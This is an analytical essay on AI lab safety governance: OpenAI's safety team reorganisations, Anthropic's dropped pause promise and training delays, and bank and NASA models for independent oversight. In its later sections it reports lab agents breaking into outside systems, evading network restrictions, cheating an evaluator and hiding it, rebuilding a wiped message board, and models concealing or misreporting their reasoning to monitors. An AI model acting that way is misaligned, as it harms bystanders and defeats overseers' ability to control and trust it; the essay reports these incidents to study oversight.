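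Altman later explained the departures to the New Yorker by saying that his "vibes" were a poor match for much traditional AI safety work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. This could describe a real disagreement about method, since Altman has long favoured learning from released products over working out the theory first. His comment also means that staff who preferred the older approach could expect limited sympathy from the person who ultimately controlled their budget.

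### From AGI Readiness to the merger with research

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and the company distributed the team's members among other groups. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready. He left because he wanted more freedom to publish and thought he could be more useful from outside, and he did not accuse the company of forcing him out. His account weakens the case that OpenAI suppressed the team, though it also suggests that the job limited what he could publish.

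A month before Brundage left, OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. Its six or seven members explained the company's mission to employees and the public, which was closer to internal communication than to testing models. OpenAI closed the team in February 2026, called the change a normal reorganisation at a fast-moving company, and made Achiam its chief futurist. The closure removed no known test or power to delay a release, though commentators often list the team alongside Superalignment.

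The changes in July 2026 affected far more of OpenAI's safety work. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese in a new post, vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Heidecke had been responsible for areas including alignment and the tests for dangerous abilities. By Stan's count, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader.

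The new arrangement has much in its favor if one accepts the technical argument for embedding. A single executive over both groups can give safety researchers access to a training run without negotiating with a rival department. Glaese also knew the field, having helped lead Google DeepMind's work on Sparrow, an early chatbot trained to follow safety rules.

The executive who now oversees both research and safety has to settle any conflict between them. Under the previous structure, a head of safety who wanted to delay a model might have had to argue with a head of research, and the disagreement could have reached the chief executive. Now she can settle it before anyone above her hears about it, so the chief executive and the board may receive a single recommendation with no sign that anybody objected.

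### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI created the Preparedness team in October 2023 to measure whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe and to plan how to contain them. Its first leader, Aleksander Madry, moved to other research in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had earlier built Facebook's Responsible AI team, was one of those who took over, and he had also moved to other work by April 2025. OpenAI advertised for a new head in December 2025 and hired one from Anthropic in early 2026. A team that changes leaders this often may find it hard to win arguments with executives who have been there for years.

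The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. According to the newspaper's account, as relayed in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological risk and cyber risk. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI, which was preparing to go public, described the change as streamlining.

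On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, its head of safety. The Next Web added this reply to the top of Constantin's article and acknowledged that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

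The two accounts agree on most of the facts, including that each specialist covers one kind of risk. They disagree about whether those specialists still form a team, which depends partly on what "team" means. If the leads share a budget, plan their tests together and produce one assessment for each model, OpenAI's description is fair. If they meet only when Jain calls them together, the Financial Times is closer to the truth. OpenAI's statement does not mention a head of Preparedness, so judging overall risk has either become Jain's job or is no longer anyone's. She is also responsible for misuse and the everyday behaviour of ChatGPT, which could leave her less time for judging overall risk.

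The reported timing is suspicious because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in that same month, and the team existed to anticipate events much like it. But a company might also reorganise after such an accident because the old structure had failed. The break-in combined hacking with unsupervised action, a risk that neither a cyber specialist nor a colleague who studies self-improvement might cover, so someone has to be responsible for noticing such gaps.

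### Robinson's case against launching and learning

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years there, and argued in The Atlantic that rearranging teams or adding rules would not be enough. According to 凤凰网, he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, which sets out which dangerous abilities OpenAI tests for and how it responds, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches.

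OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and improves the safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson accepted that the company had thrived this way, but wrote that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He added that the failures were getting bigger as the systems became more capable.

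As a hypothetical example, if each launch has a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one failure in 12 launches is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent. Learning from mistakes lowers the chance for each launch, but it reduces expected harm only if the failure rate falls by a larger factor than the harm per failure rises. If better safeguards halve the failure rate while more powerful models make each failure three times as harmful, expected harm still rises by half.

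Robinson wanted labs to copy aviation and nuclear power, which rely on several layers of protection so that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* quotes his view that the recent failures were typical of the "speed and flexibility with which people operate" at the company. But Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) also quotes him as writing that his colleagues were smart, worked hard and tried "to make good choices".

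Multiple safeguards help most when they fail independently. If three independent safeguards each miss one dangerous fault in ten, together they should miss only one in a thousand. But if the people running them are rushing to meet the same launch date, they may skip the same test, and the three safeguards may catch little more than one would. A company therefore has a practical reason to keep at least one group of reviewers whose manager is not responsible for meeting the launch date.

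OpenAI replied that it continued to improve its safety measures. It could also have argued that nobody can predict everything hundreds of millions of people will do with a new product, and that early release can reveal faults while they are still fairly harmless, as it did with GPT-4o's flattery. The aviation industry also learned much of what it knows from investigating crashes.

The defence is weaker for the accidents that worried Robinson most. Withdrawing an AI agent, as OpenAI could with a flattering chatbot, does not undo a break-in the agent has already carried out. The Hugging Face incident also happened during testing, so a slower public release would not have prevented it. An airline can investigate one crash while other aircraft fly safely, but a dangerous agent might be copied or act in many places before its developers understand what went wrong.

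OpenAI had already become more cautious by the time the essay appeared. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that the company had cancelled a model after finding safety problems in testing, stopped training its most advanced models and warned more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. It took these costly steps after the reported end of the Preparedness team, which counts against the idea that OpenAI would always launch regardless. Robinson could answer that the steps followed a break-in, as his theory of trial and error would predict.

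A week after the essay, David Robinson told the American broadcaster NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). That is harder to test than a claim about a budget or a reporting line. He resigned a day after the Wall Street Journal reported the dismissal of three safety researchers, but TechCrunch, in its coverage of his resignation, reported no connection between the two.

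### What a closure proves

Growing technology companies reorganise constantly, so it is useful to compare how often safety teams close at companies that put growth first with how often they close at companies that don't.

Suppose a safety team has a 70 per cent chance of closing within two years at a company that subordinates safety, and a 40 per cent chance at a company that does not. Someone who thinks a company is 50 per cent likely to subordinate safety, and then learns that its safety team closed within two years, should raise that estimate to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.4), or about 64 per cent. An increase of that size justifies looking further into the company, but not much more.

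Each closure multiplies the odds by 1.75, so five independent closures would raise the probability to about 94 per cent. OpenAI has reorganised its safety work roughly five times since 2024, but these events were not independent. Superalignment, AGI Readiness and the separate safety organisation all changed as their leaders left, and the merger of July 2026 may have led directly to the changes in Preparedness. If the five events had only two separate causes, the same method gives about 75 per cent.

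The leaders' departures are hard to interpret. A company may break up a team because nobody is left to run it, or the leader may leave because the team has already lost its influence. Leike's complaint about compute supports the second explanation for Superalignment. Nothing as specific is public about Heidecke.

The company's wider finances also help explain why it disbanded a safety team. If executives cut every other department by a tenth but eliminate the safety team, they have made a choice about safety. When the whole company is collapsing, they may have kept only the staff they needed to stay in business that month.

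Evidence about what happened to a team's work after a reorganization is rare, though it is better than evidence about the team's name. Meta's China anti-scam team is an exception, because staff measured the share of banned advertising before and after the company disbanded the team. No outsider has comparable figures for products before and after the closure of any of the five teams in the table.

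### Checks on a reorganisation

An employee, a regulator or an investor could learn more by asking three things some months after a company moves its safety staff.

One named person at the company should combine the separate assessments and sign the result. That person needs enough time to do this and a manager who does not lose a bonus if the launch slips. OpenAI said in its August statement that Jain is above the specialists, which partly meets this standard. The company would meet it more fully if it also said that she writes a single assessment of each model's total risk, and that the board's safety committee sees it even when Glaese disagrees.

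A reorganisation may reduce the people and computing power devoted to safety, but headcounts can hide this once staff move into product groups. A company might go from 30 full-time safety specialists to 45 people with "safety" in their job descriptions, but if each spends half their time on other product work, they equal only 22 or 23 full-time staff. The safety group's share of the company also matters, since it halves if the group doubles while the company quadruples. Computing power is easier to audit because data centres log it, although companies can relabel ordinary product training as safety research. OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team would have been simple to check if the company had stated the amount in units of computing time and published how much the team used each quarter.

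After a safety team is disbanded or moved, safety reports may arrive later or become thinner. Anyone can check the timing by comparing a model's release date with the date of its safety report. OpenAI gave paying users access to deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025 and published the safety report on 25 February. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a separate report, saying the model was not at the frontier of capability. OpenAI's Preparedness team existed during both releases, so keeping a safety team does not guarantee timely reports, and any later delays would need to be compared with this earlier record.

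To judge how thin a report is, a reader can count the tests that also appeared in the previous report, the results from outside evaluators and the cases in which the company says a finding changed the model or its release. These counts are more useful than length, because a long report can repeat standard text. A reader can also look for risks that cross the new boundaries between teams. If each section covers a single subject and no one has tested what happens when the model's abilities combine, the reorganisation has probably left a gap.

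These checks work best if somebody records the starting figures before the change. Companies could publish these figures when they announce a reorganisation. The staff who are moving could also list the tests they ran, the launches they delayed and the decisions that needed their approval, and ask a year later who has each of those responsibilities.

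## How far the social media record applies to frontier AI labs

Most of the evidence that companies subordinate safety teams to growth comes from Meta, which depends on advertising revenue. Frontier labs sell access to AI models, and some of their founders entered the business because they feared the technology. The social media record applies to these labs if they face similar commercial pressure, if that pressure overrides safety work when the two conflict, and if their safety teams' mandates exclude the decisions that growth depends on.

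### Investors, rivals and capability

Frontier AI labs are clearly under pressure to grow. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses the listing document to put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $1.5 billion a week, due whether or not a new model is ready. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes investors as having "priced speed, not risk".

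A lab's closest equivalent to engagement is capability, or what its models can do. Researchers can measure it quickly with standard tests, and customers can switch to whichever model does best. A better model also speeds up the research that produces the next one. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, this loop is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A safety measure that slows a lab's researchers can therefore slow its growth, even if no customer notices.

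In one respect, AI labs have a stronger financial incentive than social media companies to make their products safe. Facebook's users don't pay, so harm to a teenager on Instagram costs the company little unless she leaves. Anthropic sells largely to companies and developers, and a bank may cancel its contract if the coding agent deletes its records. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face harmed a bystander, and customers have less reason to pay extra for a model that is safer for other people.

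### Safety work that helps the product

Much of what safety teams do at the labs also makes models easier to sell.

| Work | How it helps the business | How it can cost growth |
|---|---|---|
| Making a model follow its user's intentions | Customers get what they asked for | Users may prefer flattery |
| Refusals and misuse filters | The company can release a stronger model | They block some legitimate requests |
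| Protecting a model from theft | Rivals cannot copy it | Researchers work more slowly |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | They reassure customers and regulators | A bad result can delay a launch |
| Limits on training or internal use | They may prevent a costly accident | They slow the next model |

Only the work in the last row is mostly restraint. A lab could spend generously on the other rows and still give its safety staff no say over how fast it trains new models. The overlap between safety and commercial interest is good for users, since a lab doesn't have to sacrifice revenue to make a model more honest. But as with Facebook's spam filters, readers can't tell from this work whether safety or growth ranks higher.

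A breakdown of spending by type of work would help, but the labs have mostly disclosed staff moves. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April 2026. By late November it had moved dozens more technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving over 100 others. That last group is about 2 per cent of Anthropic's more than 5,000 employees. These figures don't show how many people work on safety in total. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, which could mean a tenth or a half.

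*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a 2024 review, covered 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The reviewers found few or none on interactions between several AI systems, on designs that are safe from the start, or on "model organisms", which are misaligned models built for study. They expected companies to have little incentive to fill these gaps. Anthropic has since published several studies of model organisms, so a weak commercial incentive did not prevent that work. A count of papers leaves out research that the labs keep secret, sometimes for good reasons.

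Staff at the labs can at least talk about the pace of development. In summer 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, has said the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He stayed in his job. Facebook's Responsible AI team never had comparable support for questioning whether the news feed should maximise engagement. But the employees addressed their request to the government, and signing the letter does not give anyone the power to halt a training run.

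### Companies founded over safety

The best reason to expect the labs to behave differently is that some of them were founded out of concern for safety. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and the company had a safety team before it had a product. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

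Amodei argues that a careful company can make its rivals more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when a candidate accepts a job because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff can push towards safety even when competition for customers doesn't.

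In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) suspects that some candidates cite whatever they think will help them fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that Anthropic has to join the race for capability to lead on safety, and so draws rivals into both races. Amodei partly agrees, writing that being ahead gives a company more influence but "also accelerates the field".

Founders' good intentions may not last. OpenAI's founders also set it up to make powerful AI safe and beneficial, and the company has since reorganised its safety work repeatedly. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A company also gives up little by talking openly about catastrophe, and a risk warning in a prospectus can protect it if shareholders later sue. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026)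 quotes a statement accusing Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while it "races to build it first". Decisions that require a company to give something up are better evidence than either the warnings or the accusation.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that tied safeguards to its models' capabilities. For example, if a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, the policy required stronger protections against misuse and theft. If the company could not put adequate protections in place before the next level of capability, it would pause development, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

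Anthropic's policy required the company to delay a dangerous model that lacked safeguards, however much revenue the delay would cost. Facebook's launch rule had the opposite priority, since it let a loss of engagement block a safety measure.

Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in version 3.0 of the policy, on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- Its tests could not reliably show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which no longer proved that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. Better evidence required long laboratory studies, and stronger models were available by the time these finished.
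- Governments had done less than the company had hoped, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- No company could meet the higher levels alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

An Anthropic executive gave TIME a blunter reason for easing the restrictions, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The executive argued that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

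A rule that depends on a threshold is hard to apply when tests can't show which side of it a model is on, and Anthropic said it had applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases. The argument that the higher safeguards may be impossible is a less convincing reason to drop the pause, because a lab that cannot build adequate safeguards is in the situation for which it promised to stop.

Anthropic could have formally kept the promise by writing easy requirements for the higher levels, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That counts against decoupling, since the company gave up the appearance of a strict rule. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and publishes safety goals that it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments". It also reports on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside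 experts must review those reports in some circumstances.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Its executives can still decide to pause, so the policy change does not prove that the company subordinates safety to growth. But they now have to make that decision while rivals are releasing models and investors are waiting, whereas under the old rule it would have been settled in advance.

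### When racing is also the safety argument

Executives at a lab can cite safety as a reason to keep growing. In a comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Roger Dearnaley describes a hypothetical lab that believes rapid development has an 80 per cent chance of going well if it does the work and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. If the lab has an even chance of beating the rival, staying in the race gives a 70 per cent chance of a good result, compared with 60 per cent if it leaves.

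The answer can change if the lab's presence makes everyone hurry. If competition from this lab lowers the two chances to 65 and 45 per cent, staying in gives 55 per cent, and the lab should leave. Nobody can reliably measure this effect. Any lab that trusts itself more than its rivals can also conclude that it should stay, even if it is the least trustworthy of them.

A frontier lab's motive is harder to infer from its conduct than Meta's was, because continuing to train models fits both a desire for revenue and a sincere belief that others would do worse. Nobody at Meta is known to have argued that it had to keep teenagers' accounts public to protect them from a worse company. Meta's estimates also compared the lost users with the unwanted messages, so outsiders could see what it had chosen.

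### The training pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI paused for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. Nolan dates the pause to August, but it may have begun earlier, because Sam Altman had already said by 30 July that the incident had forced a pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute.

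These pauses count against a simple version of the analogy. Both companies were reportedly preparing for trillion-dollar listings, and each gave up training time even though the other might gain on it. But the accidents had created legal and commercial risks, so a company that cared only about its listing might have paused too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

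Rosenbacke and colleagues regard the power to stop a system as unproven until somebody has used or tested it. The pauses prove that the companies can stop training. But Nolan attributes both decisions to the companies, so the pauses don't show whether a safety team could have ordered one against executives' wishes.

OpenAI's new monitoring comes closer to a rule that does not depend on executives. An alert about worrying behaviour goes to its safety and security teams within 30 minutes, and training or testing pauses automatically if they cannot resolve it in that time. In most of the Facebook cases, a safety team had to persuade somebody to act, whereas here training or testing stops unless staff find a reason to continue. Staff may still learn to resolve alerts too easily when a deadline is near.

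### Doubts about the strongest models

By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models, according to the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The report relied on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They described models that were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests and that sometimes hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a false account of it. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

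Researchers told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Several employees thought executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and cited a delay in training.

The report's sources are anonymous, and they describe what they fear executives will do rather than what executives have done. In the Facebook cases, managers had already rejected a measure or launched a product over the objections of safety staff, whereas the AI companies had not released the models that worried their employees. The report is good evidence of distrust inside the labs but weak evidence that executives had already put growth ahead of safety.

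### The six-week delay

On 30 November, six days after the Axios report, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text and other data. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and limited internal use of one model pending further testing.

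Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a model-based median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, about 6 per cent of its length. The forecasters thought this estimate slightly too low. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to recover some of the lost time, "but far from all".

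Both assessments can be right, because Amodei was describing what Anthropic loses by delaying, while the forecasters were describing how the delay affects when dangerous AI arrives. A company can give up a valuable lead without postponing dangerous AI by much. The forecast leaves out the benefit of better security, which was one of the main reasons for the delay.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading reflects many things, and Amodei could not have known in advance how investors would respond. But a delay that investors reward doesn't test whether the company would accept a loss that investors disliked.

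Another LessWrong commenter wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation of models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. That would not as easily explain why more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, are moving from teams that build and run the models to work on safety and security. In 2023 Meta moved most of its Responsible AI team in the opposite direction, into the group building generative AI products.

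A less prominent promise may slow development more. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland's group estimates that keeping this promise while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants legislators to start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers two weeks hopelessly short. If the dangerous period lasts six more generations of Claude, as he supposes it might, the waits would total 84 days.

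A month before the announcement, Mowshowitz concluded from the listing document that Anthropic would not pace itself unless the whole industry did. He was partly wrong, because the delay and the 14-day wait are both unilateral. But both are short enough that Anthropic probably won't fall behind, so neither resembles the open-ended pause that the old policy required.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

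The leaders of other labs agreed with Amodei in September that AI was moving too fast. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right" and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction but left the details open. Neither man committed to a delay in these statements. Hassabis had earlier suggested, as Amodei had, that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

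Frontier AI labs have sometimes published safety reports after launching the models they cover. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the first version experimental, and published its safety report about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one the following month. These delays suggest that neither company required a finished public report before launch. They don't show whether safety staff had finished their internal tests or whether anyone had asked for more time.

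The social media record applies most directly to Meta, because it is the same company with the same chief executive. In February 2025 Meta published a framework under which it would stop developing a model whose catastrophic risks it could not reduce. That promise is stronger than any its integrity teams had, but Anthropic also made such a promise before having to act on it, and later withdrew it. Meta and Google can also pay for AI research out of advertising, which may make them less dependent on the revenue from any one model. xAI bought the social network X in 2025, so its chatbot reaches many people through a platform that depends on their attention.

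### Where a mistake could cost more

Meta introduced private accounts for all teenagers years after its staff first recommended them. The change came too late for those whom strangers had already contacted, but it could still protect everyone who joined later. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. If people lose control of a powerful AI system, however, the company may not be able to correct the mistake in a later version.

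Rare disasters also make the measurement problem worse. Suppose a delay lowers the chance of an accident that would kill a million people from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. On average the delay saves 1,000 lives, but there is a 99 per cent chance that no accident would have happened without it. The company would then see the cost of the delay and no benefit. It cannot measure the benefit with an A/B test, because it cannot run the disaster thousands of times and compare the results. However, a global catastrophe would also harm the lab's executives, so they have a personal reason for caution that Meta's executives lacked when they set defaults for other people's children.

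A review before launch protects less at an AI lab than at a social network because a model can do damage before it is released. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI wiped the message board the agents were using, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A product team might consider a rate of about one in 35,000 excellent, even though each incident was a break-in. A safety team that can only delay a release would have had no power to prevent any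 of them.

An unreleased model can also help a company grow by speeding up its research. A company could therefore satisfy employees who oppose a release, keep the model for its own researchers and advance faster than before. Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem in its reply to Axios: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The labs also write the limits they must obey. Meta chose its own 95 per cent threshold for banning suspected fraudsters, but outsiders could at least count scam ads. A lab usually chooses which dangerous capability to test for, designs or commissions the test, and decides whether an ambiguous result counts as a pass. It can then rewrite the limit. The version history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions between April and July, after the major change in February. Revisions can tighten rules as well as loosen them, and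 a policy that never changed would soon be out of date. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but it lets them change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

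## What would give a safety team independence

A safety team is independent if it can reach a conclusion that costs the company money and still keep its access, its budget and its members' jobs. NASA requires this independence for checks on software whose failure could kill astronauts. As Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the rule, the checkers need their own technical staff, managers and budget. Safety teams at AI labs usually have their own technical staff. But OpenAI's safety teams have reported since July 2026 to an executive who also oversees research, and its Superalignment team had to ask executives for computing power the company had already promised.

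### A risk executive outside the product groups

Many banks divide responsibility for risk among three groups, an arrangement auditors call the three lines model. Traders and lenders take risks and answer for the results. A risk department, led by a chief risk officer, sets limits and challenges their decisions. Internal auditors, who report to the board, check whether the other two groups do what they say they do.

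At an AI lab, the researchers who train a model and the managers who release it would be in the traders' position. A chief risk officer would set limits on the danger the company accepts and dispute any release that exceeded them. An auditor might pick 20 past releases and check whether staff had finished the required tests before each one. The biggest change is that if the head of research rejects a warning, the risk officer can take it to the chief executive and then to the board.

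The best statistical evidence for this arrangement comes from banking. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored the risk management of more than 70 large American banking groups. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive with pay closer to the chief executive's, and if its board had an experienced and active risk committee. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it, and their shares fell less on the worst days.

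This is a correlation, and cautious banks may both hire strong risk officers and make safer loans. The comparison with technology companies is also weak. A bad loan costs the bank money, so a risk officer who prevents one protects the shareholders, whereas much of the harm from a social network or an AI agent falls on other people. Banks can also estimate risk from decades of data on bad loans, while no lab has a record of AI catastrophes to use in the same way.

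A company can also remove a risk officer for doing the job well. Lehman Brothers moved its chief risk officer to another post in 2007, the year before the bank collapsed. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervisors, therefore recommends that a bank dismiss its chief risk officer only with the board's approval and disclose the dismissal publicly. An AI company could adopt the same rule for its head of safety.

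### What the companies' frameworks promise

Few AI companies have promised anything like the banks' arrangement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy scored 0 per cent on a criterion it did not mention and 100 per cent if it met the highest standard. The median overall score was 18 per cent.

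| Arrangement | How most companies scored | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed | 10 of 12 at 50% or more | 75%, six companies |
| Executive risk officer | Median 0% | 75%, Anthropic |
| Management risk committee | Median 0% | 90%, G42 |
| Central risk department | Median 0% | 50%, NVIDIA |
| Internal audit | 7 of 12 at 0% | 50%, Microsoft |
| Board risk committee | 9 of 12 at 10% or less | 90%, OpenAI and Naver |

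Most of the companies describe how they decide whether to develop or release a model, but few name anyone whose job is to challenge that decision. The median governance score is 20 per cent, but a company that copied the best governance provision from each of the 12 policies would score 75 per cent, so the low scores are not due to a lack of known methods.

Anthropic scored highest for having a risk executive because its policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and release decisions and oversees the resources for carrying out the policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this officer makes the decisions or checks them. Someone who approves a release and later judges whether the approval was sound is reviewing their own work. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results and makes recommendations, but under its policy the company's leaders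 can decide without the group.

These scores measure companies' published policies. A company may have strong internal controls that it doesn't publish, or publish rules that nobody follows. Google DeepMind scored 12 per cent for governance partly because its policy refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", without naming them. The assessment covers a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI, which produced the assessment, also helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that scored well on several governance criteria.

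### Pay, budgets and goals

A separate manager gives a safety specialist little protection if the specialist's pay still depends on the launch. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, addressed this problem in banking in 2009 with the principle that pay for risk staff should not depend on the results of the businesses they oversee.

It is hard for an AI company's safety staff to be independent if they own its shares. Suppose a head of safety owns $10 million of the company's stock, and delaying a model would lower the price by 3 per cent. Recommending the delay would cost that person $300,000. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says outside evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. The same reasoning applies to employees, although a lab that paid its safety staff only a salary might lose them to better-paid research jobs. Shares that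 staff cannot sell for ten years are a compromise, because they still reward growth but would also lose value after a disaster.

A protected budget would prevent executives from underfunding a team they did not want to close. For a safety research team, the company could promise a set number of computing hours each quarter and let the head of safety decide how to use them. That number should be a minimum. If managers treat it as a maximum, it becomes a cap like Meta's limit on how much revenue its advertiser-vetting team could cost the company.

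Companies can also include harm in product teams' goals, as Facebook had begun to do with fairness in 2021. This addresses the problem in Holmström and Milgrom's model, where employees neglect whatever their employer does not measure. But staff can game a measure of harm as easily as a measure of growth. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing to operate on the sickest patients. In its August 2026 settlement with US states, Meta agreed to respond to 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. A team under pressure could meet that target by rejecting reports unread. An auditor could detect this by re-examining a random sample of 400 closed reports, which is enough to estimate the share of wrong decisions to within about five percentage points.

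### Stop authority and the space shuttle

In January 2003 a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and struck the left wing. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The damaged wing failed on re-entry and seven astronauts died.

The board that investigated the Columbia accident found that the managers responsible for the shuttle's schedule and costs could also waive its technical requirements. It recommended giving that power to a separate technical authority funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA then gave engineers outside the programme's chain of command formal authority over technical standards.

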